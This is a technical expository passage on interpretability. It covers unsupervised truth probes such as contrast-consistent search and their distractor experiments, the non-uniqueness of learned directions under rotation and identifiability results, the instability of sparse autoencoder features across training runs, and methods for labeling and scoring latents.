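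Swapping "true" and "false", as in the previous section, leaves the symmetrized loss unchanged. The proof applies this swap to one question at a time. Because the loss is a sum over questions, swapping the answers to any subset of them doesn't change the total. (The argument also holds for the slightly different symmetric confidence term that Farquhar and colleagues use, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.) Swapping all the answers at once gives two equally good probes, while swapping them separately gives 16 for four questions and about 10³⁰ for 100.

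### How many features a linear probe can reach

The theorems allow a probe to be any function of the question, but contrast-consistent search uses only probes of the form σ(θᵀh + b), which is a much smaller family. A counting formula usually credited to Thomas Cover shows how much smaller.

The probe answers "Yes" when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Because σ is increasing and b is the same for both versions, this happens exactly when θᵀd > 0, where d is the activation for "Yes" minus the activation for "No". The answers therefore depend only on which side of a boundary through the origin each d lies on.

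Suppose that the activations have two dimensions, and that the differences for the four questions are (1, 0), (−2, −2), (0, 3) and (1, −1), in the order above. As θ turns through a full circle, the answer to each question changes twice, when θ is at right angles to that question's difference. No two of these differences lie on the same line through the origin, so the four questions produce eight separate changes. The circle thus has eight intervals, each with its own set of answers:

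| θ | Cats mammals? | Paris in Italy? | 7 prime? | Snakes have legs? | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | yes | no | yes | no | correct answers |
| (−1, −2) | no | yes | no | yes | correct answers reversed |
| (2, −1) | yes | no | no | yes | mentions an animal |
| (−2, 1) | no | yes | yes | no | mentions no animal |
| (2, 1) | yes | no | yes | yes | no obvious description |
| (−2, −1) | no | yes | no | no | no obvious description |
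| (−1, 2) | no | no | yes | no | no obvious description |
| (1, −2) | yes | yes | no | yes | no obvious description |

The restriction to linear probes excludes half of the 16 features, but in this example it keeps truth, its reversal and the presence of an animal. All eight remaining features can have a loss close to zero. If the "No" activation is the negative of the "Yes" activation and b = 0, the two readings always add to one, and making θ longer pushes them towards 0 and 1. With θ = (10, 20), for example, the loss is below 0.0001 on every question.

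For N questions and d dimensions, the number of features that a linear probe can reach is

2 · [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This assumes that the differences are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent (any N of them if N is smaller than d). Otherwise, the number is at most this large. For four questions, it gives 2 · (1 + 3) = 8 features in two dimensions, 14 in three and all 16 in four.

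The number of questions relative to the number of dimensions thus determines how much the linear restriction excludes. With ten questions in two dimensions, a linear probe can fit only 20 of 1,024 possible features. With at least as many dimensions as questions, it can fit all of them. A linear probe on a layer of 4,000 neurons can fit every possible set of answers to 4,000 questions in general position, and half of the possible sets of answers to 8,000. Contrast-consistent search subtracts the average activation for each answer word, which makes the differences add up to zero. That excludes only two more features, "yes to everything" and "no to everything".

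Requiring a low loss is stricter than requiring the right answers, because the loss also constrains the individual readings. But if the "Yes" and "No" activations are all linearly independent, which requires at least twice as many dimensions as questions, a linear probe can give them any readings between 0 and 1. Its loss on those questions can then be arbitrarily small for each of the features.

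### What unsupervised searches found in 2023

These counts show only which probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test which one a search will find. They used Chinchilla, T5-11B (an 11-billion-parameter language model) and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions). The questions came from IMDb film reviews, the reading-comprehension set BoolQ and the topic-classification set DBpedia.

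The researchers compared contrast-consistent search with two simpler methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activation differences vary most, and k-means divides the differences into two clusters. Neither uses the negation rule. A probe with random parameters was the lower baseline, and a classifier trained on the correct answers was the upper baseline. The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

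In the first experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. Without these words, all three methods recovered the sentiment of the film reviews well from Chinchilla's activations. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and PCA and k-means instead predicted which word had been added. Contrast-consistent search gave two groups of results across runs that differed only in the probe's starting values, and in a substantial number of these runs the probe predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

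Both versions of a question end in the same added word, so a direction that represented only "Banana" would give the same reading for both and violate the negation rule. To predict the word, a probe must therefore read a combination, such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". Few people would call this combination a concept, but it was more prominent in the activations than the review's sentiment.

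The effect depended on the data and the model. On DBpedia, PCA and k-means still recovered the correct topic from Chinchilla, while contrast-consistent search sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word. T5-11B's results on IMDb and BoolQ were similar to Chinchilla's, but with lower accuracies. The added word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, although some runs of contrast-consistent search still found it.

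The "Alice" experiments from the first section replaced the random words with a character's opinion, and the methods mostly predicted that opinion instead of the sentiment. Stating the opinion once was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, while the researchers stated it five times for T5-FLAN-XXL. They also pointed out that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion, because a direction that tracks whether the answer repeats the word "positive" or "negative" from her statement would give the same results.

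A subtler version used DBpedia texts, half of them about companies. The prompt showed Alice answering one question correctly and then giving wrong answers about two companies because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers then asked about a new text without giving her answer. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes for Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers about companies but did well on the other topics, so the cause was probably not an ordinary training failure. PCA and k-means still mostly predicted the true topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no such effect.

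Two further results suggest that the negation rule contributed little to what contrast-consistent search found. Contrast-consistent search and PCA agreed with each other more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, even though PCA ignores the rule. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding an instruction to Chinchilla's prompt to interpret each question literally improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the instruction should not matter if the methods detect the model's knowledge. This result is weaker evidence because the instruction may also change how the model processes the questions.

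The models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and differ enough that the rates cannot be carried over to current models, though the theorems hold for any model. More recent truth probes, such as the one in *Social Priors*, learn from labeled statements, so their success does not show that searches without labels have improved.

### Restricting what counts as a realizer

Philosophers answered Newman and Putnam by restricting which things or relations can make a theory true. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) credited Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument and accepted its core claim that if words refer to whatever makes our theory true, almost any consistent theory is true of almost any world with enough things in it. Lewis considered this absurd and inferred that something else must constrain reference.

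Lewis favored a constraint that the philosopher G. H. Merrill had proposed, under which words can refer only to things and classes that reflect real similarities in nature. Lewis made this a matter of degree. A class is more natural when a shorter chain of definitions connects it to the fundamental properties of physics. Silver things are a more natural class than metal things, and green things are less natural than either. "Grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, are less natural still, but far more natural than a random collection. The best interpretation balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of the theory.

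Putnam's general reply to such constraints was that "natural" is another word in our theory, so a shuffled interpretation can make every sentence about naturalness true as well. Lewis answered that the referents must actually be natural, and that making those sentences true isn't enough. The same distinction applies in a network. A program can compute the angle between two directions and reject any pair that is not at 180 degrees, and it will reject the same pairs however we interpret the word "opposite".

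Requiring features to be natural excludes most of those in Theorem 1, because with 100 questions, nearly all the possible features have no description much shorter than the list of their answers. But truth, the presence of an animal and Alice's opinion are all reasonably natural, so they remain. Their reversals also remain, since "false" is about as natural as "true". Lewis expected some ambiguity to remain. He thought rabbits were at most slightly more natural than undetached rabbit parts.

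His justification is also hard to apply to a hidden layer. Every direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations, and no axis in the residual stream is special, so the definitions of different directions are about equally long. Hänni's proposal to search only the features a network has learned replaces this metaphysical standard with an empirical one. The two standards can disagree, since "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed" is as contrived as "grue" but was easy to find in Chinchilla's activations. A researcher who accepts only concepts that humans find natural would correctly reject it as a candidate for truth, but might also miss real features of the network that have no simple human description.

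Newman's own amendment, which requires a relation that we already understand, has a firmer basis in a network than it had in Russell's physics. A researcher can measure the angle between two directions, their readings on an input, or the effect of changing one of them, and these measurements are repeatable and don't depend on the labels. Requiring measured relations reduces the candidates for "hot" and "cold" from 12 ordered pairs to four, and the labelings of all four directions from 24 to eight. But this requirement doesn't rule out trivial fits if the features can be arbitrary functions, because the probes in Theorem 1 satisfy a measured relation perfectly. A similar triviality result holds for causal relations when the maps from activations to concepts are unrestricted.

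The readouts must therefore be restricted too, usually to linear ones, for two good reasons. First, a neuron in the next layer also takes a weighted sum, so the network can use a linear readout in one step. Second, a complicated readout might compute the concept from information in the layer even though the network never does. But the network may not store every concept linearly, so this restriction may exclude the correct feature.

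The counting formula shows that how much linearity excludes depends on the number of questions. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, a low loss on 1,000 questions means little unless the loss is also low on questions that the search didn't use. Testing on new questions works against arbitrary lists of answers. If a researcher chooses the answers by coin flips, a probe that fits them perfectly will on average get half of the new ones right. The test does not exclude Banana/Shed, which is a systematic property of the prompts and also holds for new ones.

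Farquhar and colleagues expect that searches with more consistency rules would avoid distractions as crude as Banana/Shed. They doubt that these searches would isolate what the model knows, because the beliefs of any consistent speaker satisfy the same rules, and representing many speakers helps a language model predict text. Burns had suggested that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and then identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, since internet text reflects the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, and a model can predict it better by representing those beliefs. The number of features that behave like truth is an empirical question about each network, and it determines how much evidence researchers need beyond the consistency rules.

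## Choosing the directions to label

A labeling names a specific set of directions. The weather network came with a list of four directions, but trained networks don't, and several different lists may describe a trained network's activations equally well.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer produces the activation h, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. If we change the first layer to produce Rh, where R is any invertible matrix, and change the next layer's weights to WR⁻¹, the network still gives the same output for every input, because WR⁻¹Rh = Wh.

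For the two weather neurons, R could be a rotation by 45 degrees. With a semicolon between the rows,

R = (1/√2) · [1, −1; 1, 1] and R⁻¹ = (1/√2) · [1, 1; −1, 1].

| Report | Original activation | Rotated activation |
|---|---|---|
| hot, humid | (2, 0) | (√2, √2) |
| hot, dry | (0, 2) | (−√2, √2) |
| cold, humid | (0, −2) | (√2, −√2) |
| cold, dry | (−2, 0) | (−√2, −√2) |

Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights (1, 1), so it receives 2 on hot days and −2 on cold ones. After the rotation, its weights are (1, 1)R⁻¹ = (0, √2). On a hot, humid day it receives 0 × √2 + √2 × √2 = 2, as before. The rotated network computes the same function as the original, but its representation is local rather than distributed, because the first neuron alone gives the humidity and the second alone gives the temperature.

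This freedom disappears if the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the original hot, dry activation (0, 2) unchanged, but it turns the rotated version (−√2, √2) into (0, √2). Rotating that back gives (1, 1) instead of (0, 2), so the later layers receive different numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two kinds of change remain harmless. We can reorder the neurons, and with ReLU we can also multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number. Neither change mixes one neuron with another, so the neurons' axes have a special role in the computation. But human concepts need not lie along those axes, and the evidence on single neurons suggests that most do not.

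An assumption about sparsity can also single out a basis. Suppose a network reads texts about storms or about holidays, but never about both, and its activations include (3, 3), (1, 1) and (2, −2). Each is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), so describing it takes only one nonzero number if we use those two directions, compared with two if we use the neurons. If we require as few nonzero numbers as possible, we get (1, 1) and (1, −1), although this doesn't determine their order or length.

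### Unique up to a linear map

Identifiability theory makes the remaining freedom precise. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that give an output y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far, f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation, and g(y) is a learned vector for the next token y (a word or part of a word).

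Take two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that both use M dimensions and assign the same probabilities to every output for every input. Their hidden layers can differ only by a linear map:

1. Divide the probability of token a by the probability of token b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the ratio is the same in both models.
2. Take logarithms. The number (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) is therefore also the same in both models.
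3. Repeat this for M pairs of tokens, and make the difference vectors the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every x.

The fourth step requires enough varied tokens for the differences to span all M dimensions, which the paper calls the diversity condition. A two-dimensional model needs at least three tokens, and language models have tens of thousands.

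Real models never have exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close trained models come to this result. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much closer to linear transformations of one another than three earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem, which covers only the last hidden layer. The comparison is not a strict test of the theorem, because the four models differ in width and predictions.

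Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions, but their result covers only the part of each representation that affects the predictions. Suppose the hidden layer has three dimensions but the third coordinate of every token difference is zero. The third coordinate of f(x) then has no effect on any probability. One model could store the square of the temperature there, where a researcher could find and label it, while another model with identical outputs stores nothing there.

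Marconato and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. In one example, each text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If a flat boundary in one model's activation space separates the texts where the most likely next token is "yes" from those where it is "no", models with the same output distribution also have such a boundary. This may help explain why researchers find linear readouts for the same concepts in different models.

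Knowing a representation up to a linear map leaves much about its labels undetermined. If f′(x) = Af(x), a direction φ in the first model has the same readings as φ′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹φ in the second. For example, suppose A doubles the first neuron's activation and leaves the second neuron unchanged. The direction for "hot" moves from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), "cold" moves to (−0.5, −1), and "humid" moves from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1). "Hot" and "cold" are still opposites, because linear maps preserve linear equations between directions, such as φ_hot = −φ_cold. But the angle between "hot" and "humid" changes from 90 degrees to about 127. A definition that requires two concepts to be at right angles can therefore hold in one model and fail in another with identical outputs. Definitions written as linear equations, or in terms of readings, avoid this problem.

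A can also reverse every sign, if the token vectors change sign as well. The direction that represents "hot" in one model then represents "cold" in the other. Linear identifiability theorems apply equally to every basis of the space, so none of them determines which directions are the concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) choose directions by assuming that each activation combines only a few of them. An SAE first converts an activation h into a list of numbers z, then uses z to rebuild h:

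z = s(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function s sets most entries to zero and allows no negative ones. Researchers call the entries of z latents and the list as a whole a code. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and these columns together form the dictionary. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that aren't sparse, for instance by adding up the entries of z, and λ sets its weight. TopK SAEs, a common variant, need no penalty because they keep only the k largest entries and set the others to zero. Training usually fixes the length of each dictionary direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries smaller.

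The dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has dimensions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small.

The weather network shows how this loss can favor the wrong concepts. Since latents cannot be negative, "hot" and "cold" each need their own latent. A dictionary with the four directions for hot, cold, humid and dry rebuilds every report perfectly. So does a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which represent the four combinations of temperature and humidity.

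| Dictionary | Squared error | Active latents per report | Sum of the entries of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, cold, humid, dry | 0 | 2 | 2.83 |
| hot and humid, hot and dry, cold and humid, cold and dry | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty is 2.83λ for the first dictionary and 2λ for the second, so training favors the combinations. A researcher who looks for a latent to label "hot" will find none that responds to all hot days. Leask and colleagues describe the same effect with three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one per color and one per shape, while a larger one learns nine, one per color-shape combination, such as "blue square". The larger SAE does this because each input then activates only one latent.

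### Unique codes and unique dictionaries

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation may have several sparse codes. The standard condition for ruling this out uses the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) states that if the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes with at most m nonzero entries each. If two such codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions, with coefficients not all zero, that adds up to zero. This is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m.

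For example, take a dictionary with "rainy" at (1, 0), "windy" at (0, 1) and "stormy" at (1, 1). (We can ignore the lengths here.) No two of these directions lie on the same line, but all three are linearly dependent, because "rainy" plus "windy" equals "stormy". The spark is therefore 3. With one active latent at a time, the condition holds because 3 > 2, and each activation has at most one code. With two active latents it fails, because 3 is less than 4:

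(3, 2) = 3 · rainy + 2 · windy = 2 · stormy + 1 · rainy

One code describes a day with no storm, and the other describes a day with a storm and no separate wind.

Mutual definitions can violate the spark condition. If "hot is the opposite of cold" means x₁ = −x₂, a dictionary that contains both directions has a spark of 2, because they add up to zero. Any linear equation among a few directions also lowers the spark. For exact opposites, a researcher can keep one direction, allow positive and negative coefficients, and name each end.

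Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so researchers use substitutes. One is the restricted isometry property, which requires any linear combination of a few dictionary directions to have roughly the same length as its vector of coefficients.

Sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary can assign different codes to the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, every sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Two teams could therefore use identical directions and still disagree about which texts contain a concept.

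Whether the dictionary is unique depends on the data. Both weather dictionaries fit the four reports perfectly, but the second, which has directions for the combinations, has the lower penalty. Suppose we add reports that mention only the temperature or only the humidity, such as "hot" with the activation (1, 1). The entries of z for such a report add up to 1.41 with the first dictionary and 2 with the second. If more than about 59% of all the reports mention only one property, the first dictionary has the lower average penalty. The same network can therefore yield different directions when the researcher trains the SAE on different text.

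### Retraining on the same network

If SAEs found the one right set of directions, two SAEs trained from different random starting values should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

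By this test, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched latents had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to unrelated fragments of words. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

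A cosine similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is too low to show that two latents should have the same label. In the weather network, "hot" at (1, 1) and "hot and humid" at (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.707, so a threshold of 0.7 would count them as the same feature. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the two latents may still need different labels.

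The directions an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information it lacked.

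Larger dictionaries also contained combinations. A second SAE with 2,304 latents, trained on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a large SAE, broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

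In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the directions that do not reappear from one training run to another. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

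The unstable latents had less effect on the model. Because they were active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstructions and the model's next-token predictions much more. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface features of text, such as punctuation and fragments of words.

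The unstable directions changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned changed much less. A subspace fitted to one SAE's unstable directions captured those of a second SAE almost as well as a subspace fitted to the second SAE itself. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but a direction they learned for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane contains at most two independent directions, so an SAE can describe points in it in many different ways.

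This is good evidence that a shared subspace can produce unstable directions, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every case in a real model. The subspace in GPT-2 was also far larger than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions really use, was 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable directions. A subspace that large can contain many concepts, so it is not necessarily useful to label, even though it recurs.

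The type of SAE made a considerable difference. In the table below, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active latents (target or average) | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
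| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

With more training, the unstable share for TopK fell at first but leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The stable share collapsed, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. A convincing description of a latent therefore doesn't show that the latent recurs, which has to be checked separately.

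### Remedies and their assumptions

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the directions that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. This approach doesn't assume anything about the true features, but it requires several training runs and may discard a rare concept that the network uses.

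Wang and colleagues instead give the latents a fixed order. Their ordered SAE must reconstruct the activation from the first latent, then from the first two, and so on, so the early latents have to capture as much as possible. They proved that if the data come from a dictionary with spark greater than 2m, and every code is nonnegative with at most m nonzero entries, then minimizing this reconstruction loss recovers the dictionary, with its directions ordered by how often they are active. The order can separate two directions only if one is active more often. Contrast-consistent search uses paired questions in which true and false statements are equally common, so frequency cannot distinguish them.

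On artificial data with 100 true directions, the ordered SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. Wang and colleagues also compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which order latents only in groups, on the language model Gemma-2 2B. The ordered SAEs learned features in a more consistent order, and their earliest latents were more stable, but their average stability over the whole dictionary of 4,096 latents was lower.

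Nelson and colleagues changed three parts of the TopK design. They allowed negative entries, so one direction can serve both a concept and its opposite. They added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the restricted isometry property on combinations that occur in the data. They also replaced the encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. Their theorem guarantees that every run gives nearly the same dictionary and codes if the reconstruction error is low, the isometry property roughly holds, and the data are varied enough. In particular, no two directions can always be active together, so the weather reports don't meet this condition if each has both a temperature and a humidity.

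| SAE | Artificial data: dictionary similarity | Artificial data: code overlap | Pythia 160M: dictionary similarity | Pythia 160M: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative entries allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With penalty and five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Code overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs, divided by the number active in either. The full version was almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data with independently drawn directions, but on Pythia it was slightly less stable than the ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. It could also be that Pythia's activations fit the assumptions less well than the artificial data do. The simplest change, allowing negative entries, helped most on Pythia.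 Even when the theorem applies, it fixes each direction only up to its sign, so it cannot determine which end is "hot".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic account of the variation between SAEs. They assume that every activation combines at most K directions, called atoms, from one underlying dictionary, and that this dictionary satisfies half of the restricted isometry property (combinations of up to 2K atoms cannot be too short). They prove that if the data also cover every combination of K atoms richly enough, no other dictionary of this kind can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K directions each, and none of the same size can do it with K. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K directions for some activation. The theorem doesn't rule out a different dictionary of the same size that sometimes needs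 more than K directions, or a larger one that needs K or more.

A second theorem applies to SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. Under conditions that include each atom sometimes appearing without each of the others, an SAE close enough to optimal recovers the most common atoms, and larger SAEs recover more atoms. The theory therefore predicts that many directions in small SAEs should persist in all larger ones.

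Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which convert texts into vectors, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, whereas principal component analyses of different collections shared at most 15% and usually close to none. One latent in a small SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest SAE had a separate latent for each.

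These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, since a large SAE can keep most of a smaller one's directions and still add new directions and combinations. But a direction's persistence in larger SAEs is only indirect evidence that it is an atom, because a common combination could also persist. The similarity threshold was again 0.7, and the tests used embedding models instead of the hidden layers of models that generate text.

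The assumptions also fit mutually defined concepts poorly. Exact opposites cannot both be atoms, because their sum has length zero. "Hot" and "cold" are never active together either, so the data cannot cover every combination. Concepts that imply one another cause a further problem. Suppose "jazz", with direction a_j and activation z_j, is active only when "music", with direction a_m and activation z_m, is also active. Then for any λ ≥ 0,

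z_m a_m + z_j a_j = (z_m + λz_j) a_m + z_j (a_j − λa_m).

The right side describes the same activation with the same number of latents, each active on the same inputs, but the direction for "jazz" has changed from a_j to a_j − λa_m. For such hierarchies, the theory guarantees that SAEs correctly identify when each concept is active, but not that they recover the child's direction. A "jazz" label could therefore correctly describe when a latent is active but be attached to the wrong direction for changing the model's behavior.

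### Labeling a direction or a subspace

None of these remedies makes the directions of a real network reliably unique, so a researcher has to check the ones they plan to label. The most direct check is to retrain the SAE with several starting values and, ideally, with other dictionary sizes and texts. A few runs can mislead, because a direction that reappears 75% of the time still has about a 6% chance of appearing in ten runs out of ten, and with thousands of latents, many will do so by luck.

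If a direction recurs with high similarity and is active on the same inputs, it is reasonable to label it on its own, but it may still be the wrong direction for the concept. For example, every SAE trained on the original four weather reports could learn a "hot and humid" direction. The researcher also needs to check the direction on inputs that separate the concept from such combinations.

If the individual directions change but a small subspace recurs, it is safer to label only the subspace. For the weather network, the label would be "temperature and humidity" for the whole plane. Let the columns of B be any set of independent directions that span the subspace. The part of an activation that lies in it is Ph, where

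P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ.

Any other set of directions for the same subspace has the form BC, where C is an invertible matrix. C cancels out of the formula for P, so two teams whose SAE directions differ but span the same subspace would get the same P. They could then agree on how much of an activation lies in the subspace and on what happens when they remove that part.

A monitor that has to distinguish hot from cold, or true from false, needs a particular direction within a subspace, with a known sign. A label for the whole subspace cannot provide that, and neither can retraining alone.

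## Labeling directions one at a time

Most labeling methods deal with one concept and one direction at a time, so they don't need definitions of how the concepts relate to one another. Some search for a direction that represents a given concept, and others search for words that describe a given direction.

### Four sources of labels

| Method | Starts from | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or concept activation vector | a concept | labeled examples | a direction |
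| Network dissection | a neuron | overlap with annotated image regions | a name from a fixed list |
| Description from activating examples | a neuron or direction | inputs with the strongest readings | a phrase |
| Description from outputs | a neuron or direction | changes in the output when its activation changes | a phrase |

A researcher trains a probe for "hot" on inputs that people have labeled as hot or not hot. The researcher records the activation h on each input, then fits a direction θ and a constant b so that θᵀh + b is positive for the hot inputs and negative for the others. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) reviews a version of this method for image classifiers, the concept activation vector. The user supplies pictures that show a concept such as stripes, and random pictures as counterexamples. The vector is perpendicular to the flat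 boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The user can then measure how well it aligns with the vector for a class such as "zebra" to see how strongly the network associates the concept with the class.

Network dissection labels a neuron in an image classifier. A segmentation program divides pictures into regions with names such as "airplane" or "sky", and the method picks the name whose regions best overlap with those where the neuron is most active. The usual measure of overlap is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the neuron's region covers 50 squares of a grid, the airplane covers 60 and they share 40, the overlap is 40 / (50 + 60 − 40) ≈ 0.57. Researchers used this method to find an "airplane" neuron in a network that had learned only to classify scenes, such as hangars and airfields.

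A language model, called the explainer, can write descriptions that are not on any list. It reads the texts on which a direction has its highest readings and summarizes what they have in common. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) compares two common versions. One gives the explainer five texts with each token's activation as a number, and the other gives it 20 texts with the activating tokens marked. Researchers mostly apply this method to SAE latents, because a dictionary of 16,000 or more latents is too large to label by hand.

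These three methods all use the inputs that activate a direction. A description can also come from the direction's effect on the output. In the last hidden layer of a language model, this effect is easy to calculate. As the previous section showed, the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities there is (g(a) − g(b))ᵀh, so adding αφ to h changes it by

α(g(a) − g(b))ᵀφ.

Suppose g is (1, 1) for "sunscreen" and (−1, −1) for "coat", and we add half of the "hot" direction (1, 1). The log-odds of "sunscreen" over "coat" rise by 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2, which makes "sunscreen" about 7.4 times more likely relative to "coat". A researcher can list the tokens that gain most and summarize them. For earlier layers, the researcher has to run the rest of the network with the changed activation.

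A direction can have one correct label for its inputs and a different one for its outputs. For example, a latent that responds to plural nouns may make "are" and "were" more likely, so "plural nouns" and "promotes plural verbs" would both be accurate. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore gives each latent one description for its inputs and another for its outputs, and scores the two separately.

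### Scoring a description

The people or programs that write descriptions can be wrong, so researchers test the descriptions on new texts. For the simulation score, a language model reads the description and predicts the latent's activation on every token. If a₁, a₂, … are the actual activations and p₁, p₂, … the predictions, the score is their correlation:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²],

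where ā and p̄ are averages. Suppose the latent's activations on "The beach was hot today" are 0, 2, 0, 8 and 0, and the model predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0 from the description "the word hot". The score is 60 / √(48 × 80) = 0.97, even though the description misses the weak response to "beach".

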